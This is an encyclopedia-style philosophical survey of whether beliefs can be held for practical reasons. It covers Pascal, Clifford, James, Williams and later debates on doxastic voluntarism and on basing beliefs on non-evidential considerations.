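# Believing for practical reasons, and whether belief must respond to evidence

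## What is in dispute about belief and evidence

The ethics of belief covers philosophical and psychological questions about what people may believe and on what grounds. One of the oldest is whether people can, or should, believe something because believing it would do some good. Many philosophers think belief by nature responds to evidence. If they are right, a state of mind that someone holds for its benefits might not be a belief.

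McCormick (2019), in *Can Beliefs be Based on Practical Reasons?*, describes a parent whose child needs surgery under general anaesthetic. The parent can say two different things in favour of believing that the child will wake up and recover. The first is that nearly all children recover from this operation (say, 99 in 100). The second is that the belief would do good, because a parent who holds it will be calm, can look after the other children and will let the surgery go ahead.

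### The hospital case

To believe something is to take it to be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010), most analytic philosophers agree on roughly that much, and also that people hold most of their beliefs without thinking about them at the time and that belief comes in degrees. A parent who believes her child will recover still believes it while she sleeps, and she can be more or less sure. Belief differs from hope, which she can have at almost any odds, and from acceptance, which is treating something as true for some purpose. She can tell her other children that their brother will be home on Friday, and buy a cake, without having decided whether she thinks he will be.

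The statistics are evidence because they bear on whether the child will recover. The need for calm is a practical reason because it shows that the belief would be good to have, whether or not it is true. Calm would help the parent through the afternoon just as much if the operation were going to fail.

The parent's beliefs don't make the anaesthetic any safer, so her practical reason is separate from her evidence. The two are harder to separate in other cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a cancer patient who has read that people who firmly expect to survive are more likely to do so. If believing he will survive would raise his chances, his knowledge of that effect is arguably both evidence and a practical reason.

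A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of a belief or an act. The statistics are one, and much of the dispute is about whether the need for calm is another. A motivating reason is the reason for which someone in fact believes or acts, good or bad. Suppose the parent has read and understood the statistics, but stays convinced because she cannot face the alternative. The statistics are then a normative reason for her belief, but not her motivating reason.

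Something can cause a belief without being anyone's reason for holding it. McCormick repeats an example about Jean, who believes that Abuja is the capital of Nigeria because of a blow to the head. The blow explains the belief but is not Jean's reason for it. A sedative could make the parent optimistic in the same way. Basing is the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it, and it is missing in Jean's case. As McCormick points out, everyone in the debate grants that practical considerations can help cause beliefs. Many deny, however, that a belief can be based on them. Finding that frightened parents are more optimistic than the statistics warrant would therefore settle little, since fear might cause their optimism without being their reason for it.

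A parent who wants the belief also needs some way of getting it. Most people have direct control over picturing a pine tree, since they can do it just by deciding to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024) uses William Alston's taxonomy, which distinguishes this from several less direct kinds of control. The parent can form a belief about the recovery rate at once by opening the hospital's leaflet, but what the leaflet says determines which belief she forms. She can also try to convince herself over several weeks by reading only success stories and keeping cheerful company. If the cheerful company raises her confidence without her planning it, Alston counts that as mere influence.

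Nearly everyone accepts that people have some indirect control over their beliefs. Most contemporary writers deny that people have direct control, and Bernard Williams argued that this lack is not just an accident of human psychology. Doxastic voluntarism, the view that people can at least sometimes believe by choosing to, is usually a claim about direct control.

When people control their beliefs indirectly, a practical reason for acting can lead to a belief based only on evidence. For example, a parent who reads success stories to feel calmer has a practical reason to read them, but the belief she ends up with may rest entirely on the stories, which are evidence, though a badly skewed sample.

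### Pascal, Clifford and James

Pascal's wager, set out in his *Pensées* (published posthumously in 1670), is the classic practical argument for a belief. Pascal held that reason cannot settle whether God exists and that everyone must bet one way or the other. A person who bets on God risks a finite stake for a chance at infinite happiness. In modern notation, if *p* is the probability that God exists and *c* is the finite stake, the expected gain is *p* × ∞ − *c*, which is infinite for any *p* above zero. The argument does not raise anyone's estimate of *p*. Pascal's imagined opponent accepts it but replies that he is so made that he "cannot believe". Pascal advises him to take holy water, have masses said and act as believers act, until his passions weaken and belief comes naturally.

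The English mathematician William Kingdon Clifford first presented *The Ethics of Belief* to the Metaphysical Society in 1876, as Oliveira notes in *Clifford, William Kingdon*. In the essay, a shipowner doubts that his old emigrant ship is safe but knows that an overhaul would be expensive. He convinces himself that the ship is safe by reasoning that it has weathered many storms, that Providence will protect the families on board, and that it would be ungenerous to suspect the builders. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths and says he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because the fault lies in how he formed his belief. Clifford concludes that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". He applies this principle even to trivial beliefs, because he thinks each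 careless one makes a person more credulous and the people around him more ready to deceive.

James replied to Clifford in his 1896 lecture *The Will to Believe*. He conceded that nobody with two dollars in his pocket can believe by effort of will that he has a hundred. He allowed feeling to decide a belief only for what he called genuine options, where both answers are real possibilities for the person, the choice is momentous, and it cannot be avoided. When evidence by its nature cannot decide such an option, James held, feeling may and must decide it, since leaving the question open is also a choice and risks missing the truth. He added that some beliefs help to make themselves true. In his example, a few robbers can loot a whole train because no passenger trusts the others to rise with him. If all the passengers had that trust, nobody would attempt the robbery.

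Probably neither of James's arguments applies to the hospital parent, because there is evidence on her question and her faith does nothing to bring about the recovery.

### Four claims and how they fit together

Four claims are easy to run together here:

1. Possibility: people can believe for practical reasons.
2. Prohibition: people ought not to believe for practical reasons.
3. The constitutive claim: belief by nature responds to evidence, so a state that does not respond in the required way is not a belief.
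4. Evidentialism: only evidence can be a normative reason for belief, so practical considerations never are. The opposing view is pragmatism.

"The required way" can be read strictly or weakly. On the strict reading, a person's beliefs always follow her evidence as she sees it. On the weaker reading, she needs only the ability to respond to evidence, and fear or distraction can keep her from using it. Flores defends the weaker reading in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*. The strict reading conflicts with possibility, because if the parent's state of mind always follows the statistics, her need for calm cannot affect it. The weaker reading is consistent with any combination of the other three claims. The table gives the main positions.

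| Position | Possibility | Prohibition | Constitutive claim | Evidentialism | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People believe for practical reasons, and these are always bad reasons | Yes | Yes | Weaker reading | Yes | Yes |
| Comfort counts in favour of a belief, but never enough | Yes | Yes | Weaker reading | No | Yes |
| People sometimes believe for practical reasons and are right to | Yes | No | Weaker reading | No | Yes |
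| Nobody believes for practical reasons, because no such state is a belief | No | Either | Strict reading | Either | Yes, but a prohibition would forbid nothing that anyone can do |
| People believe for practical reasons, and belief always follows evidence | Yes | Either | Strict reading | Either | No |

Jonathan Adler and Thomas Kelly are well-known defenders of the fourth position. Adler held that a mental state based on practical reasons is not really a belief, and Kelly held that belief by its nature cannot be based on such reasons. McCormick reports both views and rejects them.

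Evidentialism does not rule out believing for practical reasons, since people may believe things for bad reasons just as they often act for bad reasons. Nomy Arpaly, whom McCormick quotes, calls it a category mistake to speak of practical reasons to believe. Even if Arpaly is right, the parent may still believe for the sake of calm, but would be mistaken to treat calm as a reason for belief. McCormick accordingly asks separately whether a belief can rest on a practical reason and whether it can do so rationally, and she answers yes to both.

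The constitutive claim also does not imply evidentialism by itself. It concerns which states are beliefs and leaves open what counts in favour of having one. The strict reading implies evidentialism only with a further premise, such as that a consideration can be a normative reason for a belief only if someone could believe for that reason. The weaker reading does not imply evidentialism even with that premise, because it does not exclude believing something in order to feel calm.

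Evidentialism is less closely tied to the prohibition than it seems. Oliveira describes Clifford's principle as a moralised version of evidentialism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the step to morality as follows: people have an epistemic duty to have sufficient evidence for their beliefs and a moral duty to fulfil their epistemic duties, so they have a moral duty to have sufficient evidence. Clifford supports the second premise largely by pointing to the harm that credulity does. But harm is a practical consideration, so a reader could accept everything Clifford says about it and still think that the parent's need for calm counts in favour of her belief, though not enough to justify it. An evidentialist might also think that the parent believes for a bad reason without thinking that she does anything morally wrong.

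The "ought" in the prohibition can also be of more than one kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a parent who smells what may be cannabis in the house. Her teenage son says it is only incense, and she knows that their relationship will suffer if she comes to think of him as a drug user. Prudentially, she ought to believe him, or at least leave the matter open, but epistemically she ought to go by the smell. Some philosophers think there is always an answer to what such a person ought to believe all things considered, while others think that in many cases there is none. The claim that people ought not to believe for practical reasons is therefore incomplete until its author says which "ought" is meant.

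### The puzzle

Suppose the surgeon tells the parent that there has been a complication and the chances are now about even. The parent nods but keeps insisting that her son will be fine. On the strict reading, she does not believe it. She is hoping, or pretending, or accepting it to get through the hour. Someone might still blame her for what she tells the other children, but she has no belief to be blamed for. If every belief had to fit the evidence, the rule against believing for comfort would forbid something impossible.

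Clifford cannot avoid the problem this way. He considers the suggestion that only the shipowner's action was wrong and rejects it as insufficient, and he says that the man "did sincerely believe" in his ship. His complaint applies only if a person can form or keep a belief against the evidence.

A defender of the strict reading might look for room for practical reasons in cases where the evidence is evenly balanced, since a belief on either side would not go against the evidence. Pascal and James both have such cases in mind. But Robert Holcot, a fourteenth-century Dominican whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in its history of voluntarism, held that when both sides of a question are open to a person, no command of the will can make him assent to one of them, and he can only suspend judgement.

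The weaker reading removes the puzzle. Someone who reads French keeps that ability when the lights go out, and the parent may likewise be able to take in the surgeon's news even while fear stops her from doing so. If so, she still believes that her son will be fine, and it makes sense to criticise her belief because she is failing to use an ability she has.

This shows only that beliefs could be held for practical reasons. A belief that persists against the evidence need not be held for a practical reason. Clifford's shipowner could point to his ship's many safe voyages, which are evidence of a sort. The cost of an overhaul may have been his reason for believing that the ship was sound, or it may only have turned his attention to the voyages, which were then his reason. Clifford's story fits either description, and so does the behaviour of a parent who keeps repeating that 99 in 100 children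 recover.

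## Whether a person can believe something by deciding to

If the parent in the hospital could decide to believe that her son will recover, and did so to stay calm, her reason for believing it would be clear. Bernard Williams argued in "Deciding to Believe" (1973) that nobody can believe something at will, because of what a belief is. People cannot blush at will either, but he considered that an accident of how human bodies work, since someone might be able to blush in much the way that most people hold their breath.

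### Williams's argument

Williams's argument takes up only a few sentences. Buckareff (2014), in *Deciding to Believe Redux*, quotes them along with a reconstruction that Barbara Winters published in 1979. In simplified form it runs:

1. Beliefs aim at truth: whoever believes something takes it to be true.
2. If a person could acquire a belief at will, she could acquire it whether or not it was true.
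3. She could not then, in full awareness, regard the result as a belief of hers and also think that she had acquired it at will.
4. So she could never think of any of her beliefs that she had acquired it at will.
5. In that case she could not know that she was able to believe at will.
6. But anyone with that ability would have to know that she had it.
7. So nobody can believe at will.

Suppose the parent decides to believe that her son will be fine, and then asks herself why she thinks so. She can answer only that she decided to, in order to feel calm, and this gives her no reason to think that he will be fine. Williams argues that she cannot remain convinced while she is aware of that answer.

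Williams meant something modest by saying that beliefs aim at truth. According to *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a handout for a university course on epistemic normativity, he meant three things: beliefs can be true or false, to believe something is to believe that it is true, and saying "I believe it is raining" is a guarded way of asserting that it is raining. The handout objects that imagining also meets the first two conditions, though it does not aim at truth. Williams probably also needs to say that a believer is convinced in a way that someone who merely imagines rain is not.

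### Acquiring a belief and keeping it

The handout points out that the phrase "whether or not it was true" can describe the belief or the choice. On the first reading, a person chooses to be in a state that has nothing to do with truth, which would hardly be a belief. On the second, she chooses to have a genuine belief, but for reasons that have nothing to do with truth. Similarly, a company might hire a scrupulous auditor to impress its investors, and the auditor would still care about accuracy. The parent might likewise want, for the sake of calm, to be really convinced that her son will recover, so it is not obvious that her aim is incoherent.

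Winters's main objection is that a belief can outlive the reasons for which a person first held it. *“Believing at will is possible”−or is it?*, a paper on self-fulfilling beliefs, quotes her example of someone who learns from a schoolteacher where the Louvre is and later sees it for herself in Paris. Likewise, the parent might acquire her belief at noon by deciding to, then hear from a nurse at one o'clock that the operation is going well. She could then coherently say that she first believed it because she chose to and now believes it because of what the nurse said. Winters does think that the parent cannot believe something while fully aware that only her will sustains the belief. This claim is weaker than Williams's and does not rule out acquiring a belief at will.

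Winters also doubts that a person can know she has an ability only by noticing herself use it. Other people could tell her, or she could infer it from what else she knows about herself. The handout adds that people know they can forget things, although nobody can know, of a particular fact, that she has forgotten it and still cannot recall it. But forgetting is not an action, and people normally know what they can do by doing it. Buckareff has a similar worry about Winters's objection, finding it odd to suppose that someone could intentionally use an ability without ever being aware of using it.

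Jonathan Bennett answered that worry in 1990 by imagining a community, Credam, whose members occasionally decide to believe something because it would be good to believe it. A Credamite who does this immediately forgets how he came by the belief. He can do it only if he already had some evidence for the proposition, though he had judged the evidence against it to be stronger, and only if forgetting would not force him to rearrange his other beliefs. If a neighbour tells him what he did, he either disbelieves the neighbour or loses the belief. Each Credamite therefore knows that he sometimes wills himself to believe things, but he never remembers having willed a belief he currently holds.

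If Credam is possible, Williams's argument fails, because Credamites know in general that they can believe at will, even though they can never catch themselves doing it. But much of Williams's point survives, because they have to forget what they did. A Credamite parent could calm herself by an act of will only so long as she did not know why she was calm. Dion Scott-Kakures argued in 1994 that believing at will is impossible, because a person has to guide her basic actions (the ones she performs without first doing something else) and cannot guide a process that requires her to leave her old point of view behind. Dana Radcliffe replied that someone can lack a belief without regarding it as unjustified, so acquiring it need not require so large a change in point of view.

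Bennett did not think humans could do what Credamites do. He looked for an explanation of why not, but none he considered satisfied him.

### Buckareff's repair

Buckareff tries to rescue Williams's conclusion by narrowing it. He argues that no one can decide to believe something for practical reasons alone, and immediately believe it as a result, while remaining aware of the whole process. Anyone who could carry out such an intention could consciously come to believe something on the basis of practical reasons alone, and he holds that no one can do that.

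Buckareff argues from transparency that a person cannot believe something by deciding to. When she deliberates about whether to believe something, that question gives way to the question whether it is true. If she weighs only the benefits of a belief, as a diner might weigh having another glass of wine, she can conclude that the belief would be worth having. She cannot say whether it is true, because she has not considered that. Buckareff adds that a person who becomes aware of one of her beliefs will have great trouble keeping it unless she can find something she regards as evidence for it. In reply to the case of people who act on hunches, he says that anyone who believes something on a hunch is treating the hunch as evidence.

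On this account, the parent never gets beyond intending to believe, so pointing out that she might find evidence later does not help. If she thought of evidence just after deciding, her belief would no longer rest on practical reasons alone. If a hypnotist noticed her intention and planted the belief, acquiring it would not be her own action.

Buckareff avoids Winters's objection, but his claim that nobody can consciously come to believe something for practical reasons alone is very close to what he wants to prove. He bases that claim on constraints on belief that he describes as plausible at first sight. His conclusion is also too narrow to cover Credam, where people forget their decisions and have some evidence to begin with. He says he has not ruled out deciding to believe for a mixture of practical reasons and evidence.

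### Hieronymi on settling a question

Hieronymi (2009), in *Believing at Will*, thinks that Williams's comparison with blushing misled the discussion by suggesting that the issue is whether people can believe "just like that". Her father could wiggle his ears without touching them, while she has to use her hands. His ear-wiggling was a basic action and hers is not, yet both are voluntary. Similarly, someone with a godlike power to make soup just by deciding that there should be some would make it more easily than other cooks, but no more voluntarily. Hieronymi therefore grants that Credamites are possible but denies that they believe at will. In her view, they make themselves believe things, as anyone can, but without the intermediate steps that other people need.

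She argues that to believe at will, a person's believing would itself have to be an intentional action, and she thinks nothing could be both a belief and an intentional action. Someone who believes that the butler did it can be asked for reasons to think him guilty, while someone who intends to run for office can be asked for reasons to run. People also have to answer for every part of an action from the moment they decide on it. If a man has decided to make soup, his wife can ask whether it is worth dirtying a pot, even if he never lights the stove.

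Suppose a Credamite decides to believe something but fails. His neighbours can ask why he wanted the belief, but not why he thinks it is true, because he does not think so yet. If believing had been part of the action he decided on, he would already have had to answer for the belief's truth. So the belief was only the product he was trying to make, like the soup.

To believe something just by deciding to, a person would have to settle whether it is true using reasons that he himself takes to show only that believing it would be worthwhile. Hieronymi compares asking why nobody can do this to asking why nobody can subtract two by adding one. Suppose a parent needs to stay calm while her son is ill. Her need for calm may settle whether it would be good for her to be convinced that he will recover. But it doesn't settle whether he will recover, and she must have settled that question to believe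 that he will.

Kieran Setiya objected that this proves too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he argued that on Hieronymi's view nobody could voluntarily intend to form a belief, and that she accepted this consequence. On her view, a person can instead intend to cause herself to believe something.

Hieronymi's account seems the best explanation of why a practical reason does not influence someone who is wondering what is true. But it still allows for a creature that could instantly give itself comforting beliefs. Hieronymi only denies that those beliefs would be voluntary actions. She also relies on how people actually understand action and belief, and says she has not argued that they must understand them that way.

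### A limit of human psychology?

In 1988, William Alston appealed to his readers' own experience rather than to the concept of belief. He asked whether they could, at that moment, start to believe that the United States is still a British colony if someone offered them $500,000,000. He found that he had no power to form beliefs this way and very much doubted that anyone did, though he conceded that this was barely an argument.

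We would expect people to fail to believe something on demand for money whether the limit is conceptual, like being unable to draw a square circle, or merely human, like many people's inability to wiggle their ears. Showing that it is conceptual requires finding a contradiction in the idea of success, as Williams tried to do, while describing a possible believer who succeeds would be enough to show that it is contingent. Credamites are the most detailed candidates, and whether they qualify depends on whether instantly making oneself believe something counts as believing at will.

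Anthony Booth gives a different argument that the limit is contingent. He says that if people cannot believe at will, they cannot suspend judgement at will either. But the arguments from the nature of belief do not apply to suspending judgement, and he thinks it would be strange if such similar inabilities had such different sources. He concludes that both are facts about human psychology. This is suggestive, but similar inabilities sometimes do have different sources.

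Sharon Ryan questions whether the bribe tests control. She says she could not bring herself to run over a mother and child for a million dollars, yet is free to do it. The cases seem different, however. Ryan does not want to run anyone over, whereas a person who badly wants the money and has no objection to believing something false about the British Empire still does not form the belief.

A better complaint is that Alston chose an extreme example. The handout distinguishes the view that people can choose to believe anything at any time, which it calls "insane", from the view that they can choose when the evidence leaves a question unsettled. The bribe example is good evidence against only the first view. Alston replied to the second separately. He thought that a person facing an unsettled question either mistakenly supposes she has a choice or only accepts the proposition without believing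 it.

### When the evidence allows more than one attitude

Carl Ginet's examples are of this kind. A juror decides to believe that the defendant is guilty, a poker player that her opponent is bluffing, and a driver 50 miles from home that she locked the front door. Ginet thinks that each decides to believe by staking something on the proposition and not preparing for it to be false, as when the driver does not turn back. Alston's reply fits the driver rather well. If her heart sinks when a neighbour phones, she had probably only accepted that the door was locked, without believing it.

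Nickel (2010), in *Voluntary Belief on a Reasonable Basis*, tries to show that belief can be voluntary without appealing to practical motives. He imagines someone who has lived for three years near apparently disused railway tracks, and who then hears a whistle and feels the vibration of a locomotive. She might conclude that a train is nearby, since nothing else sounds like that, or she might withhold judgement, since no train has ever come through. Nickel says that her evidence is adequate but not conclusive, because it would establish that there is a train only if conditions were normal, and she can't be sure they are. The same is true of a birdwatcher who clearly sees what looks like an American goldfinch but has some reason to think that a similar species may have moved into the area. Nickel holds that believing and suspending judgement are both reasonable in such cases, and that whichever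 the person does is voluntary, because it responds to reasons, it can express her character as trusting or wary, and she had an alternative.

This probably does not amount to a choice. Laughing at a joke can also express someone's character and respond to how funny the joke is, and he could reasonably have kept a straight face, but people do not usually decide to laugh. The wary person by the railway may likewise find that she is unconvinced without having chosen to be.

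Blake Roeber argues from cases in which the evidence improves gradually. A person walking towards a road sign sees only a blur at first, so she should have no view about what it says. From two feet away, she should believe that it says "Exit 15". Roeber argues that somewhere in between, her evidence supports believing and withholding judgment equally, and that she can choose between them at that point. Kurt Sylvan objected that evidence never permits both responses. Roeber replied that she could still choose to believe in that case, though her belief would be irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that whether a person can believe at will depends on whether she thinks her evidence leaves the matter open.

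This will not persuade someone who shares Holcot's view that a person in doubt can only suspend judgement, and both sides appeal mostly to what choosing a belief feels like. But if Roeber is right, a practical reason might decide whether a person believes. Conor McHugh has argued that considerations other than evidence can be a person's reasons for believing when her evidence permits the belief without compelling it. The hospital parent's need for calm could then make the difference only when the chances the surgeon gives are somewhere between about even and 99 in 100. At about even, her evidence seems to call for suspending judgement, and at 99 in 100 it seems to call for belief.

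### Beliefs that make themselves true

Rik Peels (2015) describes a case in which a chosen belief could not be false. Dr Transparent has a perfectly reliable mind-reading machine. He promises to pay a visitor $10 if, within a minute, she comes to believe that he will pay her $10, and she knows that he keeps his promises. He will pay if she believes that he will, and won't if she believes that he won't. Peels says that she can choose either belief, and may choose the profitable one partly because it is profitable.

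Let *b* be the probability she assigns to coming to believe that she will be paid. She is certain to be paid if she believes it and certain not to be if she doesn't, so the probability of payment is *b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 0 = *b*. Before she chooses, her evidence that she will be paid is therefore as good as her evidence that she will come to believe it. If she is undecided, that evidence doesn't help her. Once she believes it and notices that she does, *b* is 1, so if she can choose to believe it, her choice provides the excellent evidence she lacked.

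Richard Feldman gives the example of a person who changes his belief about whether his office lights are on by flicking the switch. He changes the lights, sees the result and believes what he sees. Dr Transparent's visitor, by contrast, has nothing to see until she has the belief. So she seems unable to acquire either the evidence or the belief without already having the other.

Peels answers that she should ask whether the belief would be justified if she had it, and she knows in advance that it would be. David Velleman similarly argued in 1989 that rules of justification exist to help people form true beliefs, so they should not forbid a belief that is bound to be true once someone has it. Gregory Antill disagrees. He distinguishes evidence that a belief would be true if someone held it from evidence that the belief's content is true. Usually, evidence of one kind is also evidence of the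 other. Here, because both beliefs are self-fulfilling, whichever one the visitor adopted would be true, but that cannot be evidence both that she will be paid and that she will not.

The published reply to Peels grants that the visitor has justification for her belief, but argues that this does not help him. If she has it when she forms the belief, she already had it a moment earlier, when she believed neither thing. Her view of the matter is the same at both moments, so according to the reply it is unclear what it could mean to say that she believes at one and not at the other. Peels could answer that the difference is that she is now convinced, and that two people with the same evidence can differ in this way. That answer would be more persuasive if her evidence had favoured the payment to begin with, as the whistle favours the train. But her evidence favours neither belief, and nothing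 in the description of the case explains how she gets from knowing that either belief would be safe to being convinced of one.

Even if she can do it, it is unclear whether she would be believing for a purely practical reason. Hieronymi notes that in some unusual cases the fact that a belief is worth having bears on whether it is true, and that someone who believes on that ground is answering the ordinary question about truth. The visitor's case is partly like this, since the belief is worth $10 only because it would make itself true. But the belief that she won't be paid would be just as sure to be true, so only the money favours one belief over the other.

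Such freedom would be limited. Andrew Reisner describes a machine that reads Alice's prediction, *n*, of the number it is about to display, and then shows *n*/2 + 1 if *n* is zero or more and *n*/2 − 1 if it is negative. If Alice expects 10, the machine will show 6. If she works this out and expects 6 instead, it will show 4, and if she then expects 4, it will show 3. Her expectation is stable only at 2 or −2, where the machine shows the number she expects. Reisner thinks she could leap from one to the other and know the answer either way, but she could not settle on any other number.

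Ordinary self-fulfilling beliefs are also much less reliable than these. Suppose that firmly expecting to survive would raise the cancer patient's chances from 40% to 50%. He can work out beforehand that if he came to expect it, he would still have a 50% chance of being wrong.

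## Whether a belief can rest on a practical reason

People can believe something for a reason without deciding to believe it, just as they are usually angry for a reason but rarely decide to be angry. A parent who reads that 99 in 100 children with her son's illness recover does not choose to be convinced, but the statistics are her reason for thinking that he will recover. So even if nobody can believe something by deciding to, she might still believe that her son will recover for a practical reason, such as her need for calm.

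### Reasons and mere causes

*Basing as Conjuring* (2015), a paper on what basing consists in, starts from Donald Davidson's insight that a reason for which someone acts is always a reason why she acts. If the same holds for belief, a parent who believes for the sake of calm must believe partly because she needs calm. But a reason why is not always a reason for which, as the example of the blow to Jean's head shows.

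A thought can cause a belief without the belief resting on it. Keith Korcz, whom McCormick quotes, points out that a person's belief that she once rode a zebra could in principle cause her to believe that Queen Elizabeth was in the Mafia. Even a thought that is good evidence for a belief can cause it without being its basis. Kelly (2002), in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, imagines having strong evidence that today will be a bad day and consulting his horoscope in the hope of better news. The horoscope also predicts a bad day, and he immediately forgets his original evidence and believes the horoscope. The original evidence supports his belief and helped to cause it by leading him to check the horoscope, but the belief rests on the horoscope.

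Some philosophers think that a belief is based on a consideration when the consideration causes it in the right way, though they have had trouble saying which way that is. Others say the person must believe that the consideration is her reason. McCormick thinks this requirement is too strong, since it seems to imply that small children and animals never believe anything for a reason. She prefers accounts that require only that a person treat the consideration as a reason. Kurt Sylvan, who holds such a view, says that a cat can treat something as prey without having the concept of prey.

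### Why the benefits of a belief seem powerless

Like Buckareff, Nishi Shah argues from transparency, the way the question whether to believe something gives way to the question whether it is true. If the parent in the waiting room asks herself whether to believe that her son will recover, she will think about the statistics and the surgeon, not about how much her other children need her to be calm.

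Shah also takes transparency to reveal a norm of belief, but one of his arguments, which Rinard (2015) sets out in *Against the New Evidentialists*, relies only on the psychology. Shah holds that a consideration is a reason to do or believe something only if it can lead a person directly to that action or belief, as a premise does in deliberation. The benefits of believing in God can lead someone directly only to an intention to take steps toward believing, such as going to church. Shah concludes that these benefits are not reasons to believe in God.

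Whiting (2013), in *Reasons for Belief, Reasons for Action, the Aim of Belief*, assumes the stronger claim that people cannot even regard a belief's benefits as justifying it. His example is Barton, whose play has just opened on Broadway. Barton knows he would be happier if he believed the critics loved it. He can treat this as a reason to read the favourable reviews, but not as a reason to believe that the critics loved the play.

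Whiting finds this puzzling, since Barton may care more about being happy than about being right. Saying that belief aims at truth doesn't solve the puzzle. A chess player must aim to follow the rules, but she can still consider a novice's feelings when choosing a move. Whiting suggests instead that people aim to have beliefs that give them reasons for action. If Hayley is deciding whether to go to the cinema, her belief that a new Wenders film is showing gives her a reason to go only if the film really is showing, and the pleasure she would get from believing it is no evidence that it's true. This may explain why people can't believe something for a practical reason, but Whiting takes it for granted that they can't.

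Juan Comesaña's denial is more limited. He says that a person does not base a belief on something she takes to be a practical reason for it. This still allows a parent who thinks "I couldn't bear to lose him, so he will live" to base her belief on her need, because she is treating that need as though it were evidence.

Kelly denies that beliefs can rest on practical considerations. He tests what a belief rests on by asking what would make the person give it up. Someone who thinks Smith is rich because he has heard that Smith won the lottery will normally change his mind on learning that the story is false. But suppose he first visits Smith to congratulate him, finds him living in a mansion and realises that he has been rich all along. The lottery story led him to his belief, but he keeps the belief when Smith tells him the story is false.

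Kelly then imagines an agnostic who follows Pascal's advice and comes to believe in God. A despot seizes power and persecutes believers. The convert sees that she would now be better off without her belief, but she still has it, and at most she starts looking for ways to lose it. If the despot had arrived while she was still trying to become a believer, she would have stopped trying. Kelly concludes that the benefits were her reason for trying to acquire the belief, not for holding it.

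Rinard objects that the test would rule out ordinary practical reasons. Suppose someone wears wool socks to go snowshoeing because they are warm. When her feet get too hot, she keeps them on until she can sit down and take off her snowshoes. Comfort was still her reason for wearing them. So a reason can disappear before the thing it was a reason for. But the cases still differ, because she keeps the socks on only because changing them takes a few minutes, whereas the convert keeps her belief because she now thinks there is a God.

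Kelly also distinguishes believing for practical reasons from wishful thinking. A wishful thinker believes something because things would be better if it were true, whereas someone who believes for a practical reason does so because things would be better if she believed it. Experiments showing that wishes affect beliefs would therefore not be enough to refute him. He admits that he has no analysis of basing and no confident answer to why beliefs can't rest on practical considerations. He hypothesizes that this is part of what makes something a belief rather than an action, and he claims only to have shifted the burden of proof.

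### McCormick's two questions

McCormick's answer to her first question, whether people can believe for practical reasons at all, goes in steps:

1. A belief rests on a consideration if the person treats it as justifying the belief, and this helps to explain why she has the belief.
2. People can do this mistakenly. Otherwise nobody could believe anything for a bad reason.
3. They can also do it without noticing. An interviewer may treat the fact that a candidate is male as a reason to think him better qualified, and have no idea that he is doing so.
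4. Nothing in this excludes practical considerations. The parent can treat her need for calm as justifying her belief, even if she is always wrong to.

However, the interviewer is treating the candidate's sex as evidence of ability. His case shows that people can be unaware of what they treat as evidence, but it doesn't show that they ever treat the benefit of holding a belief as they treat evidence. So McCormick's argument is a good reply to the claim that believing for practical reasons is impossible, but it leaves open whether anyone does it. Transparency doesn't settle that question either, because it concerns people who are deliberating, and people form most of their beliefs without deliberating.

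McCormick's best example is her friend Susan, who was dying of cancer. Susan was not religious, but believed some aspect of her would survive her death. People told her stories and dreams that they took to be evidence for this. McCormick says that these would not have convinced her, and that Susan believed it because it eased her concern for the pain of the people she loved. McCormick adds that Susan would have explained her belief by describing what she felt when she thought about dying, including a feeling that the belief was right, rather than by saying "this is comforting, so it is true". But McCormick grants that for most people, feeling that something is right includes feeling that it is true. An evidentialist could therefore say that Susan was treating an intuition as evidence.

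McCormick's second question is whether beliefs held for practical reasons can be rational. Jonathan Way argues that "believing in God would make me happy, so God exists" is a bad argument, so anyone who reasons that way reasons badly. McCormick replies that reasoning need not follow the form of an argument. For example, someone deciding whether to grade papers or hear a friend's band weighs considerations on both sides, few of which work like premises. In her view, true beliefs are themselves valuable for broadly practical reasons, so other practical considerations can also justify a belief, provided that the person doesn't have to ignore evidence.

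Arpaly's example of a cancer patient makes it hard to accept that there are practical reasons to believe. The patient's doctor says there are reasons for optimism, and the patient perks up. The doctor then explains that optimism is good for cancer patients' health, and the patient's heart sinks. Arpaly thinks the doctor has said something false, because there are no such reasons. McCormick thinks the doctor has cruelly or obtusely answered a question the patient did not ask.

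### Practical reasons that work through evidence

Leary (2016), in *In Defense of Practical Reasons for Belief*, argues that people can believe for practical reasons. On her account, a consideration is someone's motivating reason only if she thinks of it as a reason and is disposed to act or believe because she does. In her example, which McCormick repeats, Mary is a student who is usually sceptical of other people's arguments. She comes to think that she would be happier if she believed in God, and that this is a strong reason to believe. She then reads Aquinas and Anselm and hears about a friend's religious experiences. Normally none of this would convince her, but because she sees the benefit as a reason to believe, the arguments sway her more and she comes to believe.

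Leary compares Mary with Scully, an investigator whose test result makes it 80% likely that a suspect isn't human. Scully would normally want stronger evidence, but an old file reports that the suspect's tissue contained non-human DNA, so she finds the test convincing. The file is clearly one of her reasons. Leary argues that the prospect of happiness is one of Mary's reasons in the same way. This view is compatible with transparency because Leary doesn't claim that Mary could consciously reason her way to belief in God for the sake of happiness alone. Mary still has to answer the question of whether God exists, but she answers it differently because of the happiness she would gain.

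The comparison is weaker than it looks. The old file bears on whether the suspect is human, so it adds to the test result, but Mary's happiness has no bearing on whether Anselm's argument works. A few glasses of wine might also have made Mary less sceptical without being one of her reasons. Leary can reply that Mary, unlike in the case of wine, thinks of happiness as a reason to believe. But the thought of being happy might still have made her less sceptical just by cheering her up.

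Rinard thinks that people can believe things they know their evidence doesn't support. One of her examples, in *Equal treatment for belief* (2018), is a man with a phobia who knows that flying is safe but is convinced he will die if he boards the plane. *Believing for Practical Reasons* (2019) points out that earlier replies to evidentialists depended on such beliefs being possible. Rinard therefore also argues that even if belief needs evidence, or at least something that seems to the believer to be evidence, the person's reason for believing might still be something else.

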